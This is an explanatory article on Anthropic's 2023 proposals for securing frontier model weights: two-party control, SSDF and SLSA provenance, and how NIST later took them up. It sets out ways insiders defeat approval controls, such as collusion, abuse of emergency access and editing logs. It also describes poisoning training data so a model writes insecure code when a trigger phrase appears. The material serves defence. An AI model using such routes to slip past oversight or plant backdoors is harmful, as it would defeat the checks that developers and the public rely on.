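# Anthropic's 2023 proposals for securing frontier AI models, and what became of them

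## What Anthropic proposed in July 2023

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops the Claude models. On 25 July 2023 it published "Frontier Model Security", a short post on protecting frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, from theft and misuse. It recommended two security practices to every developer of such models. It wanted governments to start by requiring these practices of their suppliers, and left open whether regulation should follow. It also called for AI developers to cooperate with the state on security roughly as financial companies do. Finance is one of the sectors that the US government designates as critical infrastructure, which government and industry protect jointly.

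Four days before the post came out, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, including Anthropic. On the afternoon of July 25, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Two months later, the company issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on what safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Most of Anthropic's later security promises are part of that policy.

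### Weights, theft and insiders

A model of this kind consists mostly of numbers. During training, computers gradually adjust billions of them until the model's output becomes useful, and the finished numbers are the model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, describes them as "the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI". The weights are stored in files, and a copy works as well as the original. A thief needs only computers powerful enough to run the model, and none of the data, staff or research used to create it.

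Theft also undoes most of what a developer does to keep its model from causing harm. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model, every request goes through those servers. Amodei told the senators that a company in control of a model can monitor how people use it, alter it, or revoke a user's access, according to the official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). After an uncontrolled release, he said, "It's entirely out of your hands." He was referring to developers who publish their weights on purpose, but a company loses the same powers over a stolen copy.

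Some of Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons would not protect a stolen model. In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the day after the security post, Anthropic reported spending more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who tried to get dangerous information from its model. It described a change in training that made the model better at distinguishing harmful uses of biology from harmless ones, and a set of filters that made it harder to collect the many connected pieces of expert information an attacker would need. Filters of this sort are separate software around the model, so somebody running stolen weights on their own machines can leave them out.

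The copy keeps the effects of safety training because they are part of the weights, but those effects are not permanent. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who testified beside Amodei, pointed out that retuning a finished model for a new task costs very little compared with the hundred million dollars or so needed to train one, as Hendrix reported in *Transcript* (2023). Bengio was referring to publicly released models and gave the example of tuning one to behave as an internet troll, but the technique works equally well on stolen weights. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, an adversary could remove the safeguards in the weights and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale.

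It is hard to know how often thieves have stolen model weights, because a careful thief leaves few traces and a company that discovers a theft has reasons to keep quiet. But weights have leaked in other ways. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, brought up the leak of the first version of LLaMA, which Meta had already shared with researchers outside the company.

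Security specialists divide the people who might steal the weights into outsiders and insiders. Outsiders have to break in; *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) gives external hackers and state-sponsored groups as examples. Insiders have legitimate access to the company's systems through their jobs. Some act out of malice or for money, and others because somebody is coercing them. An insider can also be an honest employee whose account an attacker has taken over. The attacker may be in another country, but the activity appears in the company's systems as the employee's own. Stronger outer defences do little to stop someone who already has access, which is why Anthropic's first recommendation concerns what employees can do on their own.

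### The case for exceptional security

Anthropic reasoned that because future AI models could upset economic and national security within and between countries, developers must secure frontier research and models "to levels far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". Chris McKay, editor of the trade publication Maginative, quoted that sentence in *Anthropic Calls for Stringent Security Safeguards for Frontier AI Models*. Any company has a business reason to guard an asset that cost it many millions of dollars. The argument for going far beyond ordinary commercial practice is that much of the damage from a theft would fall on people outside the company.

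The post is too short to spell out that damage, but Amodei did so the same day in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (Amodei, 2023). He reported that existing models could fill in some of the difficult steps in producing a biological weapon, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from the pace of progress, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years unless developers put safeguards in place. He was open about the fact that the case in 2023 rested on a forecast, and told the senators to set policy for where the technology would be in two or three years.

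The other half of Anthropic's case concerned rivalry between states. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the head of the National Security Agency, Paul Nakasone, and the US cyberspace ambassador, Nathaniel Fick, had also warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. Amodei also saw security against theft as a condition for regulating AI at home. He argued that if the United States kept its chips and models out of rivals' hands, it would have "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" without giving up its lead. Strict testing rules might well slow American developers, and they would be harder to defend if a competitor could copy the finished product in the meantime.

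Amodei's own testimony shows a limit to this argument. He listed three ways for a bad actor to obtain a dangerous model: build one, steal one from an AI company's servers, or repurpose an open-source model if a powerful enough one becomes available. Better security guards only against theft, so its value depends on how far the guarded models are ahead of those anyone can download.

Anthropic also wanted to protect the research behind the models, which is harder than guarding the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the techniques and know-how behind a model are spread over source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a brief conversation is enough to pass some of them on. Controls on computer systems can protect what is written down, but they can do little about an employee who talks or leaves for a competitor.

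### Two practices, and how far they reach

Anthropic's first recommendation was two-party control, which it also called multi-party authorization. No employee would have permanent access to a sensitive system. Instead, employees must ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic said that even young AI labs without the resources of a large enterprise could work this way.

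Anthropic asked for two-party control on all systems that companies use to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, not only on access to the weights. McKay's otherwise fair summary mentions only "production-critical environments", and production in software usually means the live systems that serve customers. The proposal also covers the earlier stages, when engineers write the training code and run the training.

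Suppose a company requires a second person's approval before anybody can copy the weights, but not for anything else. An engineer acting alone could still alter the code that trains the next model or the software that runs the current one for customers. The company could then end up selling a model that somebody had tampered with, even though nobody had stolen anything. Such a company could truthfully say that it has two-party control over its weights and still fall well short of what Anthropic recommended in July 2023.

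The second recommendation also addressed tampering. Anthropic wanted developers to apply two existing standards for building software safely to models: the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), from the US standards body NIST, and Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a graded scheme for proving how a piece of software was made and that nobody has altered it since. Together they would give a model a chain of custody, so that a customer could trace it back to the company that made it. Anthropic called the combination a "secure model development framework".

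### Procurement first, regulation perhaps later

Anthropic thought many of the measures could begin as voluntary arrangements. Its first proposal for making them compulsory was for governments to write the two practices into their procurement contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. It mentioned regulation only as a step that might become appropriate in time.

Anthropic proposed treating the advanced AI sector as something "akin to" critical infrastructure, specifically in the level of public-private partnership in securing the models and the companies that develop them. In practice, this meant that AI labs and government agencies would share information about attackers, without the labs coming under every rule that applies to a bank or a power company. McKay left out "akin to" and reported that governments and labs "must consider treating the advanced AI sector as 'critical infrastructure'",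 which makes the proposal sound broader than it was.

Some cooperation of this sort had already started. According to GovAI, the White House adviser Anne Neuberger said that the US government had given leading AI labs cybersecurity briefings to guard against theft. Anthropic was asking for such cooperation to become more regular.

### The White House commitments and the Senate hearing

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the seven companies had already agreed on 21 July to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it, set up a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in an appropriately secure environment. This promise applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not cover Claude 2, which Anthropic had launched that month.

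Anthropic said that it had advocated for these commitments as well as joining them. Its July 25 post went further than the commitments on insider threats by proposing two-party control. Limiting access by job reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, but each of them can still act alone, which two-party control is meant to prevent. Senator Blumenthal, opening the hearing, called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable".

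In his written testimony, dated 25 July, Amodei made three policy recommendations. The first, which covered security, was that the United States secure its AI supply chain. He traced this chain from the machines that make chips to the trained models on companies' servers, which were vulnerable to "cybertheft or uncontrolled release". He wrote that companies developing frontier systems should be required to meet "stringent cybersecurity standards" when storing them. This proposal was firmer than the post's, because it called for binding standards without first trying voluntary arrangements or procurement, but narrower, because it covered only storage. The testimony did not mention two-party control or any other specific practice.

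Model theft took up little of the discussion that followed. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether the country should restrict or ban components made in China. Amodei replied that one should also think "in the other direction", about American products ending up in the wrong places, and mentioned a blog post "out today" on AI models. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said a company might spend millions of dollars training a system, only for a state, a criminal or a rogue organisation to steal it. He did not give the post's title, but the date and subject both fit "Frontier Model Security". Hawley then asked about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

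Anthropic also made two slightly different claims that day about its own practices. In the post, it said that it "is implementing" two-party control, SSDF, SLSA and other good practices. In his written testimony, Amodei told the Senate that the company had shared its views on best practices with the government and other labs, and was "moving to implement these practices" itself. The second wording suggests an earlier stage, though either could describe a project that had barely begun. Anthropic gave no dates in either document, did not say which systems already had the controls, and offered outsiders no way to check.

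## How two-party control works and where it fails

Banks use two-party control for vaults and the US military uses it for nuclear weapons. On computer systems, the second person usually approves a colleague's request from another desk instead of turning a second key.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has to find out why a server that runs the company's model keeps crashing. At many companies, she could log in to that server with her account at any time. Under two-party control, her ordinary account only lets her write code and read documentation, so an attacker who steals her password on a normal day can do no more than that.

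She therefore files a request that names the server, the time she needs and her reason. A free-text reason proves little, because anyone can write a plausible sentence. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) collects the practices of Google's security and reliability engineers. In its chapter *Design for Least Privilege*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues recommend tying each request to a record, such as a fault report or a customer case, so that software can check that the record exists and fits the request.

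The engineer also has to prove who she is. RAND's 2024 report on model weights sets out five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the most capable states. From SL2 upwards, anyone who accesses the weights or the code around them must use a hardware security key, a small device that is much harder to steal remotely than a password. They must use it again before any action if more than a short time, perhaps 60 seconds, has passed since the last check.

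Next, the request goes to a colleague, who logs in separately and approves or refuses it. The software has to stop the engineer from approving her own request, and the colleague has to know enough about the work to judge it. American nuclear safety rules explicitly require both people to understand the task well enough to notice a wrong step.

If the colleague approves, the software lets the engineer into that one server for, say, two hours, then shuts her out. It also records who asked, who approved and why. The American standards body NIST, in its catalogue of security controls, recommends ending temporary accounts automatically after a set period "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator". People forget to withdraw permissions, so a company that relies on them to remember will gradually return to permanent access.

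A log entry showing that the engineer opened a session does not show what she did in it, and Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that record sessions. They prefer narrow commands, such as one that only installs a particular settings file. The log can then show exactly what happened, and the colleague knows exactly what he is approving.

Anthropic's July 2023 outline did not mention the security key or the log, but it said the design depends on "the gamut of cybersecurity best practices" to work correctly.

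### Approving access and reviewing changes

Anthropic's examples of two-party control mix two kinds of check. A vault that needs two keys limits who can get in. Under the quality standards Anthropic cited for manufacturing, food and medical devices, a second person checks the work itself. The software equivalent is code review, in which another engineer reads a change before it takes effect.

An AI company needs both access controls and code review. If it controls only access, an engineer who cannot log in to the server can still write a program that copies the model's weights and wait for the company's automation to run it there. With code review alone, an engineer can log in and copy the weights by hand.

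*Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how Google closes the gap. Borg is the system that runs Google's programs across its data centres. At least one engineer other than the author must approve most changes to Google's source code. When somebody tries to start a program, Borg checks that it came from reviewed code and refuses to run it if it did not, even if the person starting it has every other permission.

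Code review suits AI development less well than it suits most other software development. In the same document, last updated in May 2024, Google says that iterative development of machine learning code does not lend itself to human review before deployment. Google says it uses other controls there but does not describe them. That exception covers much of the work for which Anthropic wanted two-party control. A lab could let researchers experiment freely on small models and require review for any code that accesses frontier weights. Google similarly allows fewer controls on development programs that cannot access sensitive data.

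### Nuclear weapons, the NSA and Google

Nuclear weapons are the strictest precedent. According to the US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), the two-person rule exists to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon or a critical component. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the layout of missile silos enforces the rule, because the crew must turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both in time. The Air Force also relies on other safeguards. Its doctrine lists the rule together with coded locks that keep a weapon from arming and programmes that monitor the reliability of staff.

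Anthropic's version is weaker in that the engineer's colleague approves her request and then goes back to his own work, whereas the members of a nuclear crew stay together and watch each other throughout.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, tried to apply the stricter form to its system administrators after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked secret documents about its surveillance programmes in 2013. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, thought too many people had access, and told Congress that the agency had at least 1,000 system administrators, as Route Fifty reported in *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013). Under his new rule, an administrator could open or move key information only with another administrator present. The agency also locked its server rooms and required two people to enter. Alexander warned that this would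 take time because the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix, according to CBS News' *Officials say new anti-leak measures set at NSA*.

Three years later, at the request of Congress, the Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven of the 40 measures that the NSA had adopted after the leak, visiting four sites. The auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the sites, so anyone already in the room faced one fewer barrier. They concluded that the agency had only partly implemented two-person control of its data centres and machine rooms, although Government Executive (2017) listed it among the steps that the NSA had implemented.

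The auditors also found that the NSA had not reduced the number of people with special access. When the leak happened, the NSA did not know how many there were, because it had tracked them in a spreadsheet that it could not later produce. It revoked some users' access and made them reapply, but the number then rose steadily. The NSA replied that it had made extensive progress in a short time and that no single measure could remove the threat. The auditors did not choose the four sites at random, so their findings do not give a failure rate for the whole agency. Still, the NSA had strong reasons to get this right, and it had not finished after three years.

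Google's practice is closest to what Anthropic had in mind. Barrett and colleagues advise putting the approval check into software that all of a company's services share. Engineers can then require a second person's approval for an action by changing a setting, without rewriting each service. They argue that approval makes an attack harder, since the attacker must compromise another person or disguise the request well enough to get it approved. This is the judgement of experienced engineers, who do not report how many attacks the system has stopped.

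### Why the number of eligible people matters

Two-party control is considerably weaker when more people are eligible to take part. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate this. Suppose that 50 employees may request access and approve each other's requests. Each has an independent 2% chance per year of becoming compromised, whether by turning malicious, being coerced or having an account stolen.

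If each of 50 employees independently has a 2% chance of being compromised during the year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. This is the company's risk if any employee can act alone. The chance that exactly one is compromised is 50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹, or about 37%, which leaves a chance of about 26% that two or more are. This is the risk if an attacker needs two employees. Requiring a second person therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about 2.4.

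With ten eligible employees, the same calculation gives an 18% chance of at least one and a 1.6% chance of at least two. Requiring a second person now cuts the risk by a factor of about 11.

The figures so far assume that honest approvers refuse every bad request. If they instead approve 10% of them, a lone compromised employee can sometimes succeed. For a single attempt, this raises the total risk by 3.7 percentage points to about 30% for the larger group, and doubles it from 1.6% to 3.3% for the smaller group. If the employee can try five times, with the same chance each time, the risks rise to 42% and 8%. A company should therefore investigate refused requests and not simply let people ask again.

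The risk also depends on who chooses the approver. The calculation so far assumes that two compromised employees can pick each other. If the software instead picks at random from the other eligible staff, and two people out of 50 are compromised, a request from one has a one in 49 chance of going to the other. The risk from a single attempt falls from 30% to about 7%, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from careless approval.

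| Illustrative yearly chance that a bad request succeeds, one attempt | 50 eligible | 10 eligible |
|---|---|---|
| One person can act alone | 64% | 18% |
| Two needed, honest approvers refuse every bad request | 26% | 1.6% |
| Two needed, honest approvers wave through 10% | 30% | 3.3% |
| As above, but software picks the approver at random | 7% | 2% |

Real compromises are not independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that all the approvers in a large company tend to use the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can break into one can often break into several. Adding a 1% yearly chance of an attack that takes over all of them at once raises the risk in the table's second row from 1.6% to 2.6% for the group of ten, but barely changes it for the group of 50. Google addresses this by making the requester confirm very risky operations on a separate, specially secured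 phone. The 26% figure, by contrast, is too high, because two employees who work for different attackers may never find out about each other.

Following the same logic, RAND recommends that at SL3 no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights, and no more than 50 have direct access to them, on an isolated network. AI companies may find such limits hard to keep. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, explains that many people have access to the weights because many teams work on collecting data and training a large model. The paper describes a dedicated team that monitors who has access and how they use it, and looks for ways to reduce access.

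### Getting past the second person

Two-party control fails if two insiders agree to steal together. Organisations that rely on it assume that this is rare. For example, the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a security standard for state agencies, assumes as a general principle that malicious collusion is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone. That seems reasonable for ordinary fraud, but it is less safe against an intelligence service, which can recruit a second person as it recruited the first.

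The recruits may not know whom they are helping. RAND describes how a spy can pose as someone who shares the employee's aims, for instance by telling a person who wants AI to slow down that the scheme will slow it. A spy can also ask for a small favour and then threaten to expose it. NIST suggests rotating the people who approve requests, which makes it harder for a pair to plan ahead. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest. Colleagues also need an easy way to report such behaviour.

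A careless approver can do as much damage as a corrupt one. An approver who receives a steady stream of legitimate requests gets used to saying yes, and refusing takes more effort than agreeing. Barrett and colleagues add that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a suspicious request from a manager, a senior colleague or "someone standing over their desk". They write that the system is of little value unless people can say no. They propose letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterwards, and having someone independent check all or some of the approvals. They do not estimate how often approvers give in, so the 10% in the calculation is only a plausible guess.

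The rule needs an exception for emergencies. If the approval software breaks down, somebody has to fix it without approval. Even for nuclear weapons, the Air Force permits exceptions when there is an immediate threat to people or to the weapon's security, though not during war plan exercises. Google lets engineers run unreviewed code in an emergency if they give a reason, and its software immediately notifies the central security team. Checking afterward works well for many kinds of misuse, because the company can undo the change and discipline the person. It works less well for model weights, because the company can't retrieve a copy that has already left its systems.

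RAND warns that attackers may also create an emergency by disrupting an important service, expecting the organisation to drop some of its defences in the rush to restore it. Barrett and colleagues would limit emergency access to a small team, and in some cases to particular guarded rooms, and would have people monitor every use. If engineers use emergency access every week, it becomes the normal route.

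The people who run the approval system can also defeat two-party control. An administrator who can edit the list of approvers can add an accomplice or a fake account, and one who can also edit the logs can erase the evidence. A standard remedy is to divide these powers. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* describes NIST's version, in which the staff who administer access do not administer the audit records. Google treats a change to its deployment rules as a code change, so it needs a second engineer's approval. At SL4, RAND wants the hardware to prevent anyone from editing the logs.

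An attacker can sometimes bypass approval entirely. A flaw in the approval software may let them grant themselves permission. Other ways around approval are built in, such as a command that forces a change through without review, or a way to open the files directly instead of through the usual tools. RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass approval by any of these routes. A company may also guard its main copy of the weights well but overlook a backup, a file left over from training, or a copy that a researcher meant to delete.

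Finally, an insider can misuse access that a careful colleague was right to approve. The engineer with the crashing server has a real fault to investigate, but if she copies the weights while she is logged in, her colleague has no way of knowing. A company can reduce this risk by limiting what she can do once she has access. Barrett and colleagues suggest sending such work through a closely monitored machine, where a peer may have to approve each command, which comes close to the nuclear rule. RAND would go further at SL3 and keep even authorised users from reading the weights directly, except on an isolated network. Elsewhere, users would work through software that makes it hard to extract the whole model or limits how much data can come out.

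### Can small labs do it?

Anthropic's claim that young labs can use two-party control is partly convincing. A second approver helps most when few people are eligible, as in a small lab. The lab also does not have to build everything itself, because the large cloud providers sell systems for managing access. Adding the rule is also much easier with a few servers than with 15,000 sites.

But the lab needs two qualified people available even when something breaks at night. Alexander faced this problem at the NSA, where some small sites had only one system administrator. When one person performs every role and an agency cannot divide them, Missouri's standard calls for closer auditing and personnel checks instead. Social pressure may also be stronger in a small company, where the person asking for access could be the founder.

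Protection against serious attackers takes much more than an approval rule. At SL3, RAND expects a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the staff, whichever is larger. That team does far more than run approvals, but without something like it, a lab would struggle to find the flaws and forgotten copies that let an attacker bypass the approval system. If a small lab requires a second person's approval, the rule will catch accidents and deter a lone opportunist, but it is unlikely to keep out a state.

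### The cost in time and the case for better tools

The security writer Bruce Schneier notes in *Protecting Against Leakers* that two-person control can double personnel costs. That applies most clearly when both people have to be present for the whole task. An approver at another desk spends only a few minutes on each request, but the person asking has to wait. RAND's stricter levels lengthen the wait. SL3 adds a review by security staff before any sensitive action, and SL4 delays changes to the code that handles the weights by at least 24 hours so that several people have a chance to see them.

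Anthropic conceded that security can interfere with productivity and said that there are "creative ways" to limit the effect, but it named none. Barrett and colleagues are more specific, suggesting among other things that the strictest controls be saved for the most sensitive systems, because every control has drawbacks. Anthropic's recommendation fits poorly with this advice because it makes no such distinction between systems. A company that followed it exactly would produce so many requests that reviewers would get into the habit of approving them.

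In the longer term, Google wants to make most requests unnecessary. Its reliability engineers are working towards "Zero Touch", in which people make a limited set of predictable changes through tools instead of logging in to live systems. If such a tool could show the engineer why her server was crashing and restart it, she would not need to log in. Records of temporary and emergency access can be used to identify tasks that still lack a tool. Engineers would spend less time waiting for approval, but the company would have to build and maintain the tools, which suits a company as large as Google better than a start-up.

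Research is harder to fit into this scheme than maintenance, because researchers often don't know in advance what they will need to do. RAND notes that many existing workflows give users full access to the weights and so fail its SL3 requirements. These include workflows that use popular software for interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, partly to make models safer. Until somebody builds replacements, a lab that enforces those requirements will slow down some of its own safety work.

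## Secure development standards applied to models

Two-party control makes it harder for one employee to tamper with a model, but it leaves no evidence in the finished files that the model wasn't tampered with. Anthropic's other recommendation, applying SSDF and SLSA to models, was meant to provide that evidence. Anthropic expected the two standards to carry over easily because it considered producing and deploying a model "almost identical to building software and then deploying it".

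### What SSDF and SLSA require

SSDF is a list of good practices in four groups, which cover preparing a company's people and tools, protecting its software from tampering and unauthorised access, writing software with few security flaws, and responding to the flaws that remain. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft released for comment, has the same four groups as version 1.1, from 2022.

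Each practice comes with tasks and examples. To protect its code, for instance, a company gives access only to the people and tools that need it, and might have the code's owner approve everyone else's changes. With each release, it should give customers a way to check that the files are genuine and record where every component came from.

NIST describes the results it wants and leaves each company to choose its methods and even to define terms such as "qualified person" and "well-secured". Two companies can truthfully claim to follow SSDF even if one is much more secure than the other, so outsiders could learn little from Anthropic's 2023 statement that it was implementing the framework.

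SLSA is narrower and easier to check. It concerns provenance, a verifiable record of where a file came from and what people did to it. Building software means turning the source code that programmers write into the files that computers run. SLSA's *Build* page grades how far a customer can trust the record of that step:

| Build level | Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
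| L1 | A record of how the developer built the package | Mistakes and poor documentation |
| L2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

At L1, an engineer could write a false record herself. At L2, a shared platform writes and signs the record, so later changes to the package can be detected. At L3, the platform also isolates jobs from each other and keeps its signing key away from the code it is building, so a malicious job cannot forge its own record.

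If an engineer inserts malicious code before the build, even an L3 platform will build it and sign an accurate record of the build. SLSA's designers dropped their requirements for source code in version 1.0 and restored them as a separate track in version 1.2. Anthropic's post did not name a level, so a company at L1 could say it was implementing SLSA and have no protection against a deliberate attack.

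### One model's chain of custody

Suppose a company trains a model on text from the web, trains it further so that it refuses dangerous requests, and then loads it onto servers for customers.

The chain starts with the data and the code. The company's software calculates a hash of each data file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character in the file does, and records which reviewed version of the training code is in use. Just before training, it calculates the hashes again. If someone has tampered with the stored files since the data team approved them, the hashes no longer match and the job stops.

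Next, the computing platform, rather than the engineer who started the training job, creates and signs a record of the code version, data hashes, software libraries, settings and any earlier model that the job started from. An engineer can no longer train a model with altered code on another machine and pass it off as the product of the approved run.

During training, the software periodically saves the weights in files called checkpoints. The company hashes and signs the final checkpoint. A hash alone would not be enough, because an intruder who can replace the weights can probably also replace a hash stored beside them. Creating a valid digital signature requires a secret key that the intruder does not have.

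The chip maker NVIDIA, which also publishes models, describes a format in which one signature covers a list of hashes for all the model's files. The list includes the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model processes. If an attacker changes one of these smaller files, which also affect the output, the signature becomes invalid even if the weights are unchanged.

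Finally, the servers check the signature before they load the model. According to one signing tool's description on PyPI, a public index of Python software, the tool tests whether the signature is valid, then recalculates the files' hashes and compares them with the signed ones. This reveals whether anyone has altered the model in storage or on its way to the servers. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) recommend checking every time somebody uses the model, including as the starting point for another model. In this example, the second round of training would begin with a check of the checkpoint from the first.

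The servers also need to check that a model is the version the company has approved for release. The company also signed the checkpoint from the first round, which had not yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests. If the servers accept anything with the company's signature, an insider could load that checkpoint without raising an alarm. Software companies have a similar problem with old releases that contain known flaws, and Booth and colleagues' draft of SSDF 1.2 suggests blocking unauthorised rollbacks to them.

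A signature's reliability depends on who controls the signing key. An insider who can sign anything, or who can change the weights before the company signs them, can give a sabotaged model a record that looks valid. The company can reduce that risk by requiring a second person to approve each signature. It can also use Sigstore, an open-source signing service with a public, append-only log. If the company monitors the log, it may notice a signature that it did not make.

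Anthropic expected "any AI system deployed" to have a chain of custody, but only those who hold a model's files can check it for themselves. That includes cloud providers that host the model and anyone who downloads a published one. Many customers use Claude over the internet and never receive the files, so they have to trust that the company's servers loaded the right model.

### Where a model is like software

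A model's supply chain is much like software's throughout. A model is a set of files that an automated job produces from code and other inputs, and it runs inside ordinary programs. Maruseac and colleagues based their diagram of a model's supply chain on SLSA's diagram for software. A model also needs data and sometimes an earlier model, but they judged the risks to be mostly the same as for software.

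Some model files can carry malware. Google (2025) notes that models sometimes include arbitrary code as well as weights, and an attacker can use that code to take over the computer that loads the file. Developers can use safer file formats and scan models for malware, as they would any other download.

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is NIST's guidance on applying the SSDF to AI. It explains that the usual methods of tracking and reproducing software suit the code that defines a model but do not fully cover the weights, which get their final values only during training and fine-tuning. Developers cannot track every aspect of that process, so the guidance advises them to follow the practices as far as they can and document any gaps.

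### Where the comparison breaks down

With ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes check a developer's record by rebuilding the program from the same source code and comparing the hashes. This rarely works for a large model, partly because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

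Thousands of processors share the work of training a frontier model, and the order in which the system adds their results can vary. The order slightly changes the totals, and each small difference affects the steps that follow. Two runs that nobody has tampered with can therefore use the same code and data but produce different weights, and so completely different hashes, which means that a hash mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

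Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows the run. An outside checker would still need the data, matching hardware and software, and enough money to repeat the run. None of SLSA's build levels requires anyone to repeat a build, so an AI company can still reach L3. But outsiders cannot easily check the company's build record without trusting the platform that generated it.

Poisoned data is a more serious problem because it can get through without breaking any link in the chain. Suppose an attacker publishes web pages designed to make a model write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The company collects the pages along with millions of others, hashes them, trains on them and signs the resulting model. Every record is accurate, and the signatures prove that the company trained on the data it collected, including the attacker's pages.

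Poisoned training data poses a similar risk to a hidden flaw in somebody else's code. Software developers can at least read that code, though they may miss the flaw. Google calls a model's weights "uninspectable", and nobody can read all the text used in training. Booth and colleagues recommend searching the data for anomalies and verifying its origin where possible, but they acknowledge that developers do not always know the origin. If a company later learns that a source was poisoned, good records allow it to work out which of its models were trained on that source.

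Even with clean data, provenance shows who made a model and how, but not how the model will behave. A correctly signed model may refuse a dangerous request and then comply when the user rephrases it. Developers have to test for that separately, and NIST's guidance recommends testing again whenever they retrain a model or add new data sources.

Flaws are also harder to fix in a model than in conventional software. A programmer can often change a few lines and rebuild the program, but an AI developer may have to retrain the model and cannot be sure that the new version will otherwise behave as before. Booth and colleagues advise developers to allow for the time and expense of rebuilding a model, and to decide in advance when they would return to an earlier version. Anthropic's post also described the two standards as "largely translatable" to models, which is easier to defend than "almost identical".

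### Tampering and theft

The chain of custody protects a model's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered it, but does little to stop copying. A stolen copy has the same hashes and passes the same signature check as the original, and the thief can run it without checking either. If the thief retrains the copy to remove its safeguards, the hashes change and the signature no longer links it to the company it came from.

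SSDF does more than SLSA to prevent theft because it also covers who can access the code. NIST's guidance applies this to AI by recommending that developers permit only indirect access to model weights, much as RAND does at SL3. The guidance also suggests that developers consider preventing all human access.

### What became of the request to NIST

Anthropic had encouraged NIST to extend SSDF to model development. NIST approved guidance that does this, SP 800-218A, on 25 July 2024, exactly a year after Anthropic's post. NIST wrote it because President Biden, in Executive Order 14110, had directed the agency to produce a companion to SSDF for generative AI and powerful general-purpose models.

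NIST gathered ideas for the guidance at a workshop in January 2024. Akin's *NIST Hosts Workshop on Secure AI Software Development* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the participants. It does not list Anthropic, but the list may be incomplete. Anthropic made its request before both the order and the guidance, but the timing alone does not show that the request influenced either.

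The guidance keeps SSDF's structure and adds six tasks. Developers should:

- monitor their development systems for suspicious activity;
- protect training data from unauthorised access and changes;
- protect model weights in the same way;
- check data for signs of poisoning before using it;
- track where the data came from, and note when they do not know;
- include inputs designed to fool the model in training and testing.

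Both of Anthropic's recommendations appear in the details. Booth and colleagues suggest hashes, digital signatures, encryption, multi-party authorization and computers cut off from other networks as extra protection for weights. They also add SLSA to SSDF's provenance task as one way for developers to share their records. They rate protecting the weights from access and tampering as high priority, but supplying signatures and tracking provenance as only medium.

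Anthropic had compared both producing and deploying a model to the same steps in software, but NIST's guidance does not cover the deployment or operation of AI systems. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST describes it as a starting point rather than a checklist.

The guidance remained in place after President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. A copy of the framework's web page from that month, NIST (2025), still described the guidance as supporting the order. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page, as updated on 13 April 2026, no longer described it that way but still listed it as final.

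NIST's draft revision of SSDF does not bring models into the main framework. The draft of version 1.2, released on 17 December 2025, adds one practice on continually improving security and another on making software updates reliable. Its list of changes does not mention AI. NIST planned to finish the revision by 31 March 2026, but in April its page still listed version 1.1 as the final version. Model developers therefore have to use SSDF and the AI guidance together.

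### Signing tools and their adoption

NIST recommended signatures but didn't provide a tool to make them. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of such a tool. The project's leads, Maruseac and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and the AI security company HiddenLayer, explained that people upload models to public sites such as Hugging Face with no indication that the files match what the creator trained.

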